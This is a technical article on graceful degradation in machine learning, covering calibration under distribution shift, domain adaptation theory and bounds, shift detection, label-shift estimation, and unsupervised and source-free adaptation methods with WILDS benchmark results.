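# Adapting a deployed model to unfamiliar inputs: domain adaptation as a means of graceful degradation, and its cost

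## Graceful degradation and the case for domain adaptation

Graceful degradation is the ability of a system to lose performance gradually as conditions worsen. The term comes from fault-tolerant computing, where the problem is usually a broken part. In the related machine learning sense, a model degrades gracefully if its performance falls as little, and as visibly, as possible when its inputs move away from its training data. Domain adaptation is one way to achieve this by updating the model for its new conditions, typically with unlabelled data (examples without correct answers attached). An update takes computing time and can make the model worse, so an operator has to compare it with leaving the deployed model unchanged, or frozen.

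### From broken parts to unfamiliar inputs

Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, proposed a precise way to state what a program may do when it cannot do what it should. They give the program a set of specifications, ordered from strict to loose, and it follows the strictest one that its environment allows. For example, a queue that should hand out its oldest item may instead hand out the oldest item that no other process has locked, which they class as "undesired but tolerated" behaviour. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, distinguish graceful degradation from fault tolerance. A fault-tolerant system behaves correctly as long as failures stay within an assumed limit, usually a number of simultaneous failures, while graceful degradation concerns what happens when failures exceed that limit.

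*Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) illustrates graceful degradation with the control software of a lift. A dispatcher component normally selects the next floor for the drive to visit. If the dispatcher fails, the drive stops at every floor, which is slow but still delivers the passengers. Shelton and Koopman call a system "brittle" if the failure of any one component makes the whole system fail, and they score a design by how many combinations of working and failed components leave it with some use. Their analysis assumes that a failed component stops sending messages, so the rest of the system can detect the failure. They leave out the harder case of a component that keeps sending well-formed but wrong values.

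Machine learning mostly deals with that harder case. An image classifier that receives a photograph unlike any in its training data has no broken parts, and its output looks normal. Researchers call such a photograph an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021), a survey centred on computer vision, applies the older term to this problem and defines graceful degradation as minimising the effect of the errors that OOD inputs cause.

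Dymond illustrates the problem with two imagined systems. A disaster-response drone surveys a coastline after a tsunami and sorts its camera footage into flooded areas, collapsed buildings and unaffected areas, so that rescuers can decide where to send help. A smart city automatically processes traffic and crowd data, which change with the seasons, public holidays and football matches.

### Confident errors

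For Dymond the trouble with OOD inputs lies less in the errors themselves than in the manner in which they occur, because models often make them with high confidence. The confidence in question is usually the softmax confidence. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score $z_i$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

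Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the classifier reports the first class with 94% confidence. The formula has no option for "none of these", so a photograph of something outside all the classes still receives a full set of probabilities, one of which may be high. If the drone's model labels a flooded village "unaffected", an operator has a reason to look again when the confidence is 40%, but will probably move on when it is 94%.

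Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model makes predictions at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where zero is perfect.

Dymond's premise that unfamiliar inputs produce overconfidence holds less well for some newer models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image architectures (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on the ImageNet collection of photographs and on shifted versions of it. On ImageNet-V2, one of the shifted versions, the older models' calibration error rose by between 0.016 and 0.051, as earlier work would predict, while the newer models' error fell by between 0.022 and 0.037. The improvement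 is partly luck, because the newer models start out underconfident on familiar images and a shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the underconfidence.

The improvement does not seem to extend to images from survey drones or satellites. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 frozen image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a small classifier to use, on satellite and aerial scenes with simulated disturbances such as cloud. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, calibration error on clean scenes was about 0.02 for both encoders trained on satellite and aerial imagery and those trained on everyday photographs. At the third grade of cloud, the encoders trained on satellite and aerial imagery were more overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.44 compared with 0.25 for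 the others.

### Passive and active responses

Dymond sorts the possible responses by whether the model changes after deployment. In a passive response, the model stays fixed. Given an input it cannot handle well, it can signal uncertainty and leave the decision to a person, which includes abstaining from a prediction. It can also give a coarser answer, such as reporting that an area is flooded without naming the type of land under the water. Dymond's passive responses also include zero-shot classification, in which a model identifies classes from descriptions without having had examples of them.

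*TrustMix*, a method that Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, built explicitly for graceful degradation, shows how far a passive response can go. It combines the model's own prediction $p_f$ with a cautious fallback $p_0$ that the user chooses in advance:

$$p(y \mid x) = T(x)\,p_f(y \mid x) + (1 - T(x))\,p_0(y \mid x)$$

The weight $T(x)$ depends on how far the input lies from the training data. It is guaranteed never to rise as that distance grows, and to shrink to zero at extreme distances. (For classification, the method mixes raw scores instead of probabilities.) Fitting the method requires only held-out data of the familiar kind, with no retraining of the model and no OOD examples. Far from the training data, however, the user gets the fallback. On the drone, that would mean a "don't know" about the flooded village, which is better than a confident mistake but does not locate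 the flood.

Passive responses also need some signal that the model is in trouble, and a shift that harms the predictions can also make that signal unreliable. At the heaviest cloud in the tests of Lehmann and colleagues, mean accuracy fell to 0.15, yet a rule that withheld low-confidence predictions withheld almost none. Standard corrections to the confidence scores did not fix this. Similarly, Hekler and colleagues found that with EVA, at the two most severe grades of image corruption, every recalibration method they tried left calibration worse than no correction. A distance signal such as the one in *TrustMix* may work better, and Ziomek and colleagues report that larger distances went with worse predictions on their tasks. But Lehmann and colleagues also found that under corruption, the internal representations of satellite-trained encoders moved less than those of the other encoders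 while losing just as much useful information. A distance computed from such representations might therefore stay small despite that loss.

Active responses change the model, and Dymond distinguishes them by the size of the change. In active and continual learning, an operator labels inputs that the model found difficult, and the model learns from them. Domain adaptation retrains the model for a whole new environment while the task stays the same. Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks beforehand so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Domain adaptation is the natural candidate when a model must keep doing the same task in a different place or season and there is no time to label thousands of new images.

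### What Dymond claims for domain adaptation

A model's source domain is the conditions under which developers trained it, and its target domain is the new conditions in which it must work. For a city's cameras, the source might be summer streets and the target winter streets. The two domains can differ in several ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label stays the same, as when snow covers the road but the correct label for a bus is still "bus". Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before, as when fewer cyclists ride in January. Winter brings both shifts, and they call for different remedies, so an operator has to judge which kind is present before choosing a remedy.

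Dymond's main claim is that domain adaptation could solve the problem of moving outside the training domain if the operator has enough unlabelled examples from the target domain and three other conditions hold. The examples must share the feature space of the training data, which in practice means inputs of the same form, so a switch from colour photographs to radar would not qualify. Both domains must have the same set of labels. The target must also be a "known unknown", a kind of unfamiliar input that the operator can anticipate and prepare for. Domain adaptation cannot begin without target data, and with only a little, Dymond expects it to fall short of the desired performance unless the change is small.

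Dymond offers both the smart city and the drone as cases for domain adaptation, but the smart city meets these conditions far better. Winter comes every year, and the city's cameras collect unlabelled images of it all day. A drone team may not know which coastline it will fly over until the tsunami has struck. The team has few images of that coastline at first and needs a map within hours.

Dymond warns, however, that domain adaptation can be intensive to train and needs large computational resources, so "quick adaptation might not be achievable", and recommends meta-learning where speed matters. This is not quite consistent with a slightly earlier passage in the survey, which lists both methods as ways to adapt quickly. Dymond also gives no timings or memory figures, so the warning is a reasonable expectation from 2021 rather than a measurement.

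The evidence for the benefit is firmer but narrow, and comes mainly from two 2019 studies. One achieved the best accuracy at the time on four of seven object-recognition benchmarks, and the other transferred a model from synthetic street scenes to real ones. Neither study followed a system in use. Dymond concedes that researchers in domain adaptation concentrate on accuracy and neglect how confident a model is when it is wrong, so better accuracy on these benchmarks does not show that confident errors became rarer. Adaptation also creates an administrative problem, because organisations verify and validate software before they deploy it, and a model that changes afterwards is no longer the one they checked.

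In the section on domain adaptation, Dymond concludes that these methods apply to aleatoric uncertainty, which seems inconsistent with the survey's own definitions. He defines aleatoric uncertainty as coming from randomness in the data themselves, and epistemic uncertainty as arising because the training data do not represent what the model now receives. A new domain is a gap in the training data, and adaptation, when it works, fills that gap with target data, so these methods seem to address epistemic uncertainty instead. Dymond also calls epistemic uncertainty the most relevant kind to graceful degradation, and the abstract describes active approaches as updating the model under epistemic uncertainty.

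On a charitable reading, Dymond was describing the situation after adaptation, when the target has become familiar and only ordinary noise remains. Elsewhere the survey does use "aleatoric" loosely for anything within the trained distribution. The distinction still matters in practice. If a camera model fails because its training data contained no snowy roads, images of snowy roads can help, but if snow on the lens hides a pedestrian completely, no update can recover the missing information. Lehmann and colleagues similarly caution that their simulated clouds count as covariate shift only to the extent that the label remains recoverable.

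### What an update involves, and when it can happen

A neural network makes a prediction with a forward pass, in which the input goes through the layers in order to produce scores. Training adds a backward pass. The computer starts from a number that measures how bad the output was, works back through the layers to calculate how a small change to each parameter would alter that number, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The backward pass takes extra time and requires keeping intermediate results from the forward pass in memory until it finishes. A frozen model needs only forward passes. Computers usually process inputs in batches, groups that go through the network together, and many adaptation methods adjust the model once per batch.

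A system's latency is the time from an input's arrival to the system's prediction, and its throughput is the number of inputs it can process per second. *Failure-Resilient ML Inference at the Edge through Graceful Service Degradation* (Hanafy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies small computers placed near cameras and sensors, and divides the rate at which inputs arrive by the throughput. If the result exceeds one, inputs queue up or the system drops them. In the paper's example, a computer running one image model at 24 frames per second cannot also take over a failed neighbour's work at that rate, but it can if the neighbour's camera slows to 10 frames per second. Updating a model on the same processor that makes predictions would use up capacity in the same way. At 24 frames per second, the system has about 42 milliseconds per frame, so a model that needs 30 milliseconds to predict leaves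 about 12 for learning.

How much this matters depends on when the update takes place. In unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA), engineers retrain the model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, normally on a large computer and before they redeploy it. The two studies Dymond relies on use this setting, and the warning about heavy training fits it best. A city that starts in November with last winter's images has time to wait for the retraining.

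Source-free adaptation also retrains the model on unlabelled target data, but without the original training data. The operator may never have had that data or may not be allowed to keep it, for instance because the images show identifiable people. Leaving it out reduces storage and processing, but it also leaves no labelled examples to help the model retain what it learned before.

Test-time adaptation (TTA) adjusts the model on the inputs it receives while it is making predictions, usually without the source data. The drone could then begin to adapt with its first images of the coast, and no one would need to know in advance which coast it would be. But every adjustment has to fit into the time and memory available on board. Engineers who retrain a model before redeployment can also compare it with the frozen one on labelled images and discard it if it is worse. With TTA, rescuers may act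 on the output of a model that nobody has tested since it changed a second ago.

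## Judging whether a shift can be adapted to without labels

Unlabelled images from a new environment show an operator how the inputs have changed, but not what the correct answers are. Whether they can help a model adapt depends on how the old and new conditions are related. Learning theory makes this dependence precise, and an operator can check part of it with simple tests on unlabelled data.

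### An upper limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often a classifier can be wrong in a new domain. It covers classifiers that choose between two classes, such as "damaged" and "undamaged":

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

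Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the target error, the share of target inputs that the classifier $h$ gets wrong. The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the same share for source inputs, and engineers can measure it on labelled source images kept out of training. The set $\mathcal{H}$ contains every classifier that training could produce, for example one network under every possible setting of its parameters.

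The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how different the two domains are for classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Any two of these classifiers disagree with each other at some rate on source images and at some rate on target images. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs. If some pair disagrees on 2% of summer images but on 30% of winter images, half the divergence is at least 28 percentage points. This requires no labels, because it compares the classifiers only with each other. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues approximate a divergence of this kind by training another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, with better performance indicating a larger divergence.

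The last term, $\lambda$, is the error of the best joint classifier, meaning the one member of $\mathcal{H}$ with the smallest sum of source error and target error:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right]$$

The joint error term in the bound on target error is small if a single classifier could do well in both domains. Nobody can measure this term without target labels, because one of its two parts is an error on the target domain. In *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) mark this bound and most of the later alternatives in their list as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

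Suppose the source error is 5% and half the divergence is 10 points. If $\lambda$ is 4 points, the target error is at most 19%. If $\lambda$ is 60 points, the limit is 75%, which is too high to be useful. Collecting more unlabelled images makes the 10-point estimate more precise (the full theorem has an extra term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow), but it doesn't help distinguish a $\lambda$ of 4 from one of 60.

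The operator has to judge $\lambda$ from other knowledge. A city that labelled some images last winter can get a fair idea of this winter's $\lambda$ by training one model on both seasons and checking whether it does well on both. A team flying drones over an unfamiliar coast has no such labels, so it can only consider whether a person would recognise a collapsed building there by the same signs as in the training images.

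### How aligning the domains can do harm

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the divergence, so many UDA methods train the network to make it small by aligning the two domains. They adjust the network's features, the numbers it computes from an image before the final decision, until the features have the same distribution in both domains. But the best joint classifier then has to use the aligned features, so $\lambda$ can rise while the divergence falls.

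A simple argument about class proportions shows how. Suppose that 10% of buildings in the source are damaged and 50% in the target, and that alignment is perfect. The final decision depends only on the features, so the classifier flags the same share of buildings, $r$, as damaged in both domains. A classifier that flags a share $r$ when the true share is $\pi$ must get at least $|r-\pi|$ of the buildings wrong. Therefore

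$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge |r - 0.1| + |r - 0.5| \ge 0.4$$

The adapted classifier flags the same share of buildings in both domains, so its two error rates sum to at least 40 percentage points. If it makes no mistakes in the source, where 10% of buildings are damaged, it also flags 10% in the target, where 50% are damaged, and so misses at least 40 damaged buildings out of every 100 buildings there. If it flags 30% instead, its error rate is at least 20% in each domain. A frozen model may do badly for other reasons, but it can flag more buildings where there is more damage.

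Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general lower bound:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\right)^2$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound applies when the distance between the class proportions, $Y$, is at least as large as the distance between the features, $Z$. With 10% damaged in one domain, 50% in the other, and perfect alignment, the bound is only about 7 points, much looser than the 40 points above. However, it also covers imperfect alignment, where the minimum total error it implies falls as the features differ more. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align features while minimising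 source error "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ, and proposes matching the features within each class instead.

Equal class proportions do not make alignment safe either. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. Half the inputs in each domain are positive, and the rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" is correct for both domains. Adding one to the source inputs and subtracting one from the target inputs aligns them perfectly on the range from 0 to 1, but the source positives now lie exactly where the target negatives lie. At every point, any rule applied to the shifted inputs is wrong in exactly one domain, so its two error rates sum to 100%.

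Zhao and colleagues adapted digit classifiers between three collections of real images with different class proportions. They used adversarial alignment, in which one network learns features while a second is trained to identify which domain an image came from using those features. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. Stopping near the peak would have avoided most of this decline, but an operator without target labels cannot tell when accuracy peaks. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives further examples, with partly overlapping domains, in which training on source data alone beats alignment.

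### What more unlabelled data cannot settle

Dymond's conditions do not guarantee that domain adaptation works. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined three other assumptions: small divergence, small $\lambda$ and covariate shift. No algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions, however much unlabelled data it receives.

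Their proof uses pairs of target domains that look identical without labels. For example, suppose closely spaced points on a line are numbered in order. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all negative, and the target consists of the even-numbered points, which are either all negative or all positive. The points are so tightly interleaved that the divergence is tiny for a classifier that splits the line in two. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no point occurs in both domains and so none changes its label. An algorithm receives the same data in both cases, but every answer that is right in one is wrong in the other, so its expected error rate is at least 50% in at least one of them. The source and target share a feature space and a set of labels, so Dymond's conditions on those two things do not rule out the example.

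A camera almost never records the same image twice, so assuming that the same image keeps the same label barely constrains how a model should label a photograph of a snowy street. The assumption becomes useful only if we also assume that similar images have similar labels, for a sense of "similar" that fits the task.

A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together guarantee success, but the upper bound implies that this holds even for a model trained only on the source. The theoretical guarantee is therefore strongest where the frozen model would have been adequate anyway, and much weaker where an operator most wants to adapt.

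In the same paper, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues test reweighting, in which engineers retrain on the source data but give more weight to examples that resemble the target inputs. They construct two tasks with identical source data and identical unlabelled target data. Reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one task, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other, where the target labels are the reverse of the source labels in the same region.

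These are worst cases, and Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that such analyses overweight situations that are hard but rare. They instead average over possible situations and measure difficulty by how uncertain the target labels remain once the learner has seen all the data. If the classifiers that are still plausible disagree about the winter images, the problem is hard. An operator using this approach would have to supply an assumed distribution over possible situations. More encouragingly, Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which unlabelled target data provably reduce the number of labelled source examples a learner needs, although the total amount of data required can be very large.

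Dymond's conditions seem incomplete, even though real shifts often have helpful structure and adaptation improves accuracy on some benchmarks. To be confident, an operator has to know how winter differs from summer, and ten times as many images cannot replace that knowledge.

### Detecting a shift

An operator can at least detect whether the inputs have changed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways to do this in *Failing Loudly*, using two datasets of small images and shifts they created themselves.

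An operator can test for a shift by training a domain classifier. The operator mixes equal numbers of old and new images, trains the classifier on half of them to tell old from new, and tests it on the other half. If the domains are the same, it should be right about 50% of the time. If it is right on 560 of 1,000 held-out images, the result is very unlikely to be chance, because guessing would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts.

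Comparing the deployed model's own outputs on old and new images takes less compute, and it needs no extra training because the model already produces those outputs. A two-sample test estimates how likely the observed difference would be if both sets came from the same distribution. Rabanser and colleagues run one test per class on the softmax outputs. With ten classes and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, they report a shift only if at least one class shows a difference that chance would produce less than 0.5% of the time. This approach detected shifts best overall in their experiments.

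Neither test measures whether a shift makes the model less accurate. A domain classifier will separate snowy streets from dry ones almost perfectly, even if the deployed model recognises buses equally well in both. Elsahar and Galle, in *Reducing risks and advancing the decision-making process for Natural language Processing Models*, examined more than 500 simulated shifts in text. Larger shifts generally went with larger losses of accuracy, but the loss for a shift of a given size depended on the model, and measures of shift can mislead when the change is irrelevant to the task. A test can also miss a harmful shift, since inputs can change without changing the distribution of outputs.

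Rabanser and colleagues suggest a compromise that needs a few labels. The domain classifier ranks the new images by how confidently it assigns them to the target, and a person labels those at the top. If the deployed model gets many of them wrong, the shift is probably harmful. The model's accuracy on these images does not estimate its overall accuracy, because they were chosen for being the least typical.

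### Estimating the class proportions

Under label shift, unlabelled data can be used to measure the shift as well as detect it. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate the new class proportions from the model's outputs and its known error rates.

Suppose that on labelled source images, a model flags 80% of damaged buildings (its true-positive rate) and 10% of undamaged ones (its false-positive rate). After a new disaster, it flags 38% of all buildings. If a share $\pi$ of them is damaged, then $0.38 = 0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$, and so

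$$\pi = \frac{0.38 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.40$$

Out of 100 buildings, the model flags 32 of the 40 damaged ones and 6 of the 60 undamaged ones, for a total of 38. This is close to the true count of 40 only because the 8 missed buildings and the 6 false alarms happen to nearly cancel. If only 10% of the buildings were damaged, the same model would flag 17%.

For more than two classes, Lipton and colleagues use a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class, and solve the corresponding equations. The method requires that each class still looks the same, that the target contains no new classes, and that the model's answers distinguish the classes well enough for the equations to have a single solution. It still works if a class disappears. The model can be inaccurate, but a weak model magnifies sampling error. In the example, a 2-point error in the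 flagged share becomes about 3 points in the estimate. If the model flagged 50% of damaged buildings and 40% of undamaged ones, the same error would become 20 points.

The operator can then reweight the source examples. If 10% of source buildings were damaged and 40% of target buildings are, each damaged source example gets a weight of 4 and each undamaged one a weight of two thirds. Lipton and colleagues retrain the model with these weights. If the model is well calibrated on source images, the operator can instead apply the weights to its predicted probabilities, which raises a 20% probability of damage to 60%. This takes a few multiplications per prediction and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

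All this depends on the classes still looking the same. If the new disaster causes damage that is harder to see from above, the true-positive rate might fall to 0.5, and then flagging 38% of buildings would mean that 70% are damaged. If rubble in the streets raises the false-positive rate to 0.3, the same 38% would mean that only 16% are damaged. The calculation gives 40% in every case. An estimate below zero or above 100% would reveal a broken assumption or a small sample, but an estimate of 40% is plausible and wouldn't reveal the error.

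### Choosing a response

Knowing how the data arise helps to decide which kind of shift is present. Lipton and colleagues note that label shift is a natural assumption when the class causes the observation, as a disease causes symptoms. An outbreak of pneumonia changes how many patients have the disease, but not what it looks like on an X-ray.

Real shifts often combine several kinds of change. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, point out that both the proportion and the appearance of damage differ between disasters. A model can still be adapted to some combinations without labels if the shift has a restricted form, such as the one that *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution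 Shift* (2026) concludes that, without such a restriction, unlabelled inputs can describe the change in features, but certifying how a method performs on each class requires a labelled sample from the target.

A small labeled sample is enough to estimate the model's overall error rate. Labeling 100 randomly chosen images gives an estimate within about 10 percentage points, and labeling 400 gives one within about 5. Estimating the error rate on a rare class takes more labels, since a class that makes up 1% of the images will appear about once in 100.

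| What has changed | Example | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | Snow covers the road, but a bus is still a bus | Adapt, and compare the result with the frozen model | The old labels still apply and unlabelled images show the new appearance, but success depends on a small $\lambda$ |
| Class proportions only | Fewer cyclists ride in January | Reweight, and avoid aligning the features overall | The model's outputs and known error rates reveal the new proportions, while alignment would force errors |
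| Appearance and class proportions | A new disaster causes more damage, of a different kind | Collect a small random sample of labels before adapting | Very different proportions can produce the same outputs |
| Meaning of the labels | An agency starts to count minor damage as "damaged" | Collect labels and retrain | The same image now needs a different answer, and the images themselves may not have changed at all |
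| New classes | Delivery robots appear on the pavements | Abstain on unfamiliar inputs, then label them | The model has no output for the new class, and the estimate of proportions is no longer valid |

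## Retraining on unlabelled data before redeployment

An operator who has unlabelled images from the new conditions, and some time before the model must work in them, can retrain it offline. Most UDA methods minimise a sum of two losses, or measures of error:

$$L = L_{\text{source}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{adapt}}$$

The source loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.94 gives a loss of 0.06, and a probability of 0.02 gives a loss of 3.9. The adaptation loss needs no target labels, and the methods differ mainly in how they compute it. The engineers choose the weight $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the joint error $\lambda$ in the previous section.

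### What the methods minimise

Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares simple statistics of the network's features in the two domains. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, used this version:

$$L_{\text{CORAL}} = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert^2 + \lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2$$

Each training step puts a batch of source images and a batch of target images through the network. The vectors $\mu$ hold each feature's mean over a batch, and the matrices $C$ hold the covariances, which describe how the features vary together. If one feature averages 0.2 on summer images and 0.8 on winter images, that difference alone adds 0.36 to the loss. Two sets of features can differ even when their means and covariances match, so CORAL may not remove the whole shift.

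Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) use adversarial alignment, with a second network, the discriminator, in place of the fixed statistics. If $f(x)$ stands for the features of an image and $D$ for the probability that the discriminator gives to "source", the discriminator's loss is

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\left[\log D(f(x))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in T}\left[\log\left(1 - D(f(x))\right)\right]$$

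Each training step updates the discriminator's parameters to reduce $L_D$ and the main network's parameters to reduce $L_{\text{source}} - \lambda L_D$. The main network therefore gradually learns features that the discriminator cannot separate by domain. When the discriminator can only guess, $D$ is 0.5 for every image and $L_D$ is about 1.39. Because the two networks have opposing objectives, engineers must also balance one against the other. CORAL and DANN both align each domain as a whole, so both can force errors when class proportions differ between the domains.

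Self-training relies on pseudo-labels, the model's own predictions used as if they were correct. For a target image with pseudo-label $\hat y$, a typical loss is

$$L_{\text{self}} = \mathbf{1}\left[\max_k p_k(x) \ge \tau\right] \cdot \left(-\log p_{\hat y}(A(x))\right)$$

The factor in front equals one if the model's confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$ and zero otherwise, so uncertain images contribute nothing. $A(x)$ is a distorted copy of the image, for example with altered colours or a missing patch, and the network learns to give the copy the same label as the original. Self-training depends on confidence scores that a shift can make unreliable, and the network also trains on any wrong label that passes the threshold.

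The timing of the pseudo-labels also matters. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update them at every batch. Noisy Student first trains a teacher network fully on the source labels and uses it to label all the target images. It then trains a student on both sets with distortions added, and the finished student becomes the next teacher.

Recent methods for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in a scene, update the teacher continuously. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, give the usual rule:

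$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.999$, the teacher's parameters move a thousandth of the way towards the student's at each step, so a few bad batches barely change the pseudo-labels. The method that Englert and colleagues tested also gives less weight to images where the teacher makes low-confidence predictions for many pixels. It also trains the student to match the teacher's labels when parts of the image are hidden.

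These refinements made a large difference in adapting a model from video-game scenes to Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs. The metric was mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. Pseudo-labels that the source model produced once and never updated raised mIoU from 71.8 to 73.6, while the full method raised it to 79.8.

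Self-supervised side tasks take their answers from the images themselves. In rotation prediction, engineers turn each image by an angle $r$ of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to identify the angle:

$$L_{\text{rot}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x,r}\left[\log p(r \mid R_r(x))\right]$$

Sun, Tzeng and colleagues proposed in 2019 to train a network on side tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting how an image has been rotated, using images from both domains. The network learns these tasks alongside the labelled source task, so the same features have to serve all of them. A network that can tell when a photograph of a snow-covered bus has been turned on its side has probably learned something about snow-covered buses, even without labelled examples. The side task has to suit the images. Rotation would probably teach the network little about photographs taken straight down from a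 drone, because they have no natural upright position. In a common variant, engineers train on the side task first and on the source labels afterwards.

### Adapting without the source data

An operator without the source images can either use source-free adaptation to retrain on the unlabelled ones or collect a new labelled set. A city that licenses a model may receive only its parameters, and a small computer retraining in the field may not have room to store the source images. Privacy law can also make them unavailable, and *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

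SHOT, which Liang, Hu and Feng introduced in 2020, is a widely used source-free method. It divides the trained network into a feature extractor and a final classifier. The classifier stays fixed, and the extractor changes until target images produce features that the old classifier can sort. The fixed classifier partly makes up for the missing source data, because its parameters still record where each class lay among the source features. The extractor minimises

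$$L_{\text{SHOT}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[H(p(x))\right] - H(\bar p) + \beta\, L_{\text{pseudo}}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy $H$ of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Minimising the average entropy makes each prediction confident, but a network could achieve that by putting every image in the same class. Also minimising $-H(\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average prediction over many images, counteracts this, because $H(\bar p)$ is high only if the predictions are spread across the classes. Minimising the two terms together is called information maximisation.

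The remaining term is a cross-entropy on pseudo-labels, which SHOT obtains by clustering the images. For each class, it computes a centre by averaging the target features, weighted by the predicted probability of that class. It gives each image the class of the nearest centre, then recomputes the centres from those labels and assigns the images again. An image slightly on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary can therefore receive the label of the cluster around it. SHOT in its original form is an offline method because it needs repeated passes over a stored collection, although engineers have since also run it on live streams.

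Rewarding a spread of predictions is risky when one class is rare. Suppose 10% of buildings are damaged. Perfect, fully confident predictions then average 0.1 for "damaged" and 0.9 for "undamaged", and the entropy of that average is 0.33. If the model instead confidently labels half the buildings damaged, the entropy rises to 0.69, so the information-maximisation terms favour the wrong predictions. The fixed classifier and the pseudo-labels may prevent this error, but they are not guaranteed to.

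### Results on realistic shifts

For years researchers tested adaptation mostly on artificial shifts, such as from photographs to sketches. Sagawa and colleagues built WILDS 2.0 from eight tasks in which the shift arises in practice, for example because hospitals stain tissue slides differently. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to an earlier labelled benchmark. Depending on the task, these come from the source domains, the target domains, the validation domains (whose labels engineers use for tuning) or extra domains with no labels. In their experiments, they used target examples for every task except iWildCam and CivilComments, where they used examples from extra domains because there were no target examples.

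The table gives each method's score on labelled target data not used in training. Higher scores are better, and a dash marks a combination that nobody ran. "Further pre-training" means training on a self-supervised task with the unlabelled data before ordinary training. For text, the task was to predict hidden words, and for images it was SwAV, which trains a network to assign differently cropped and recoloured copies of an image to the same cluster.

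| Dataset and task | Score | Ordinary training | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Further pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species at new cameras | Macro F1 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Camelyon17: tumours in slides from a new hospital | Accuracy | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| FMoW: land use in later satellite images | Accuracy, worst region | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
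| PovertyMap: wealth from satellite images of new countries | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
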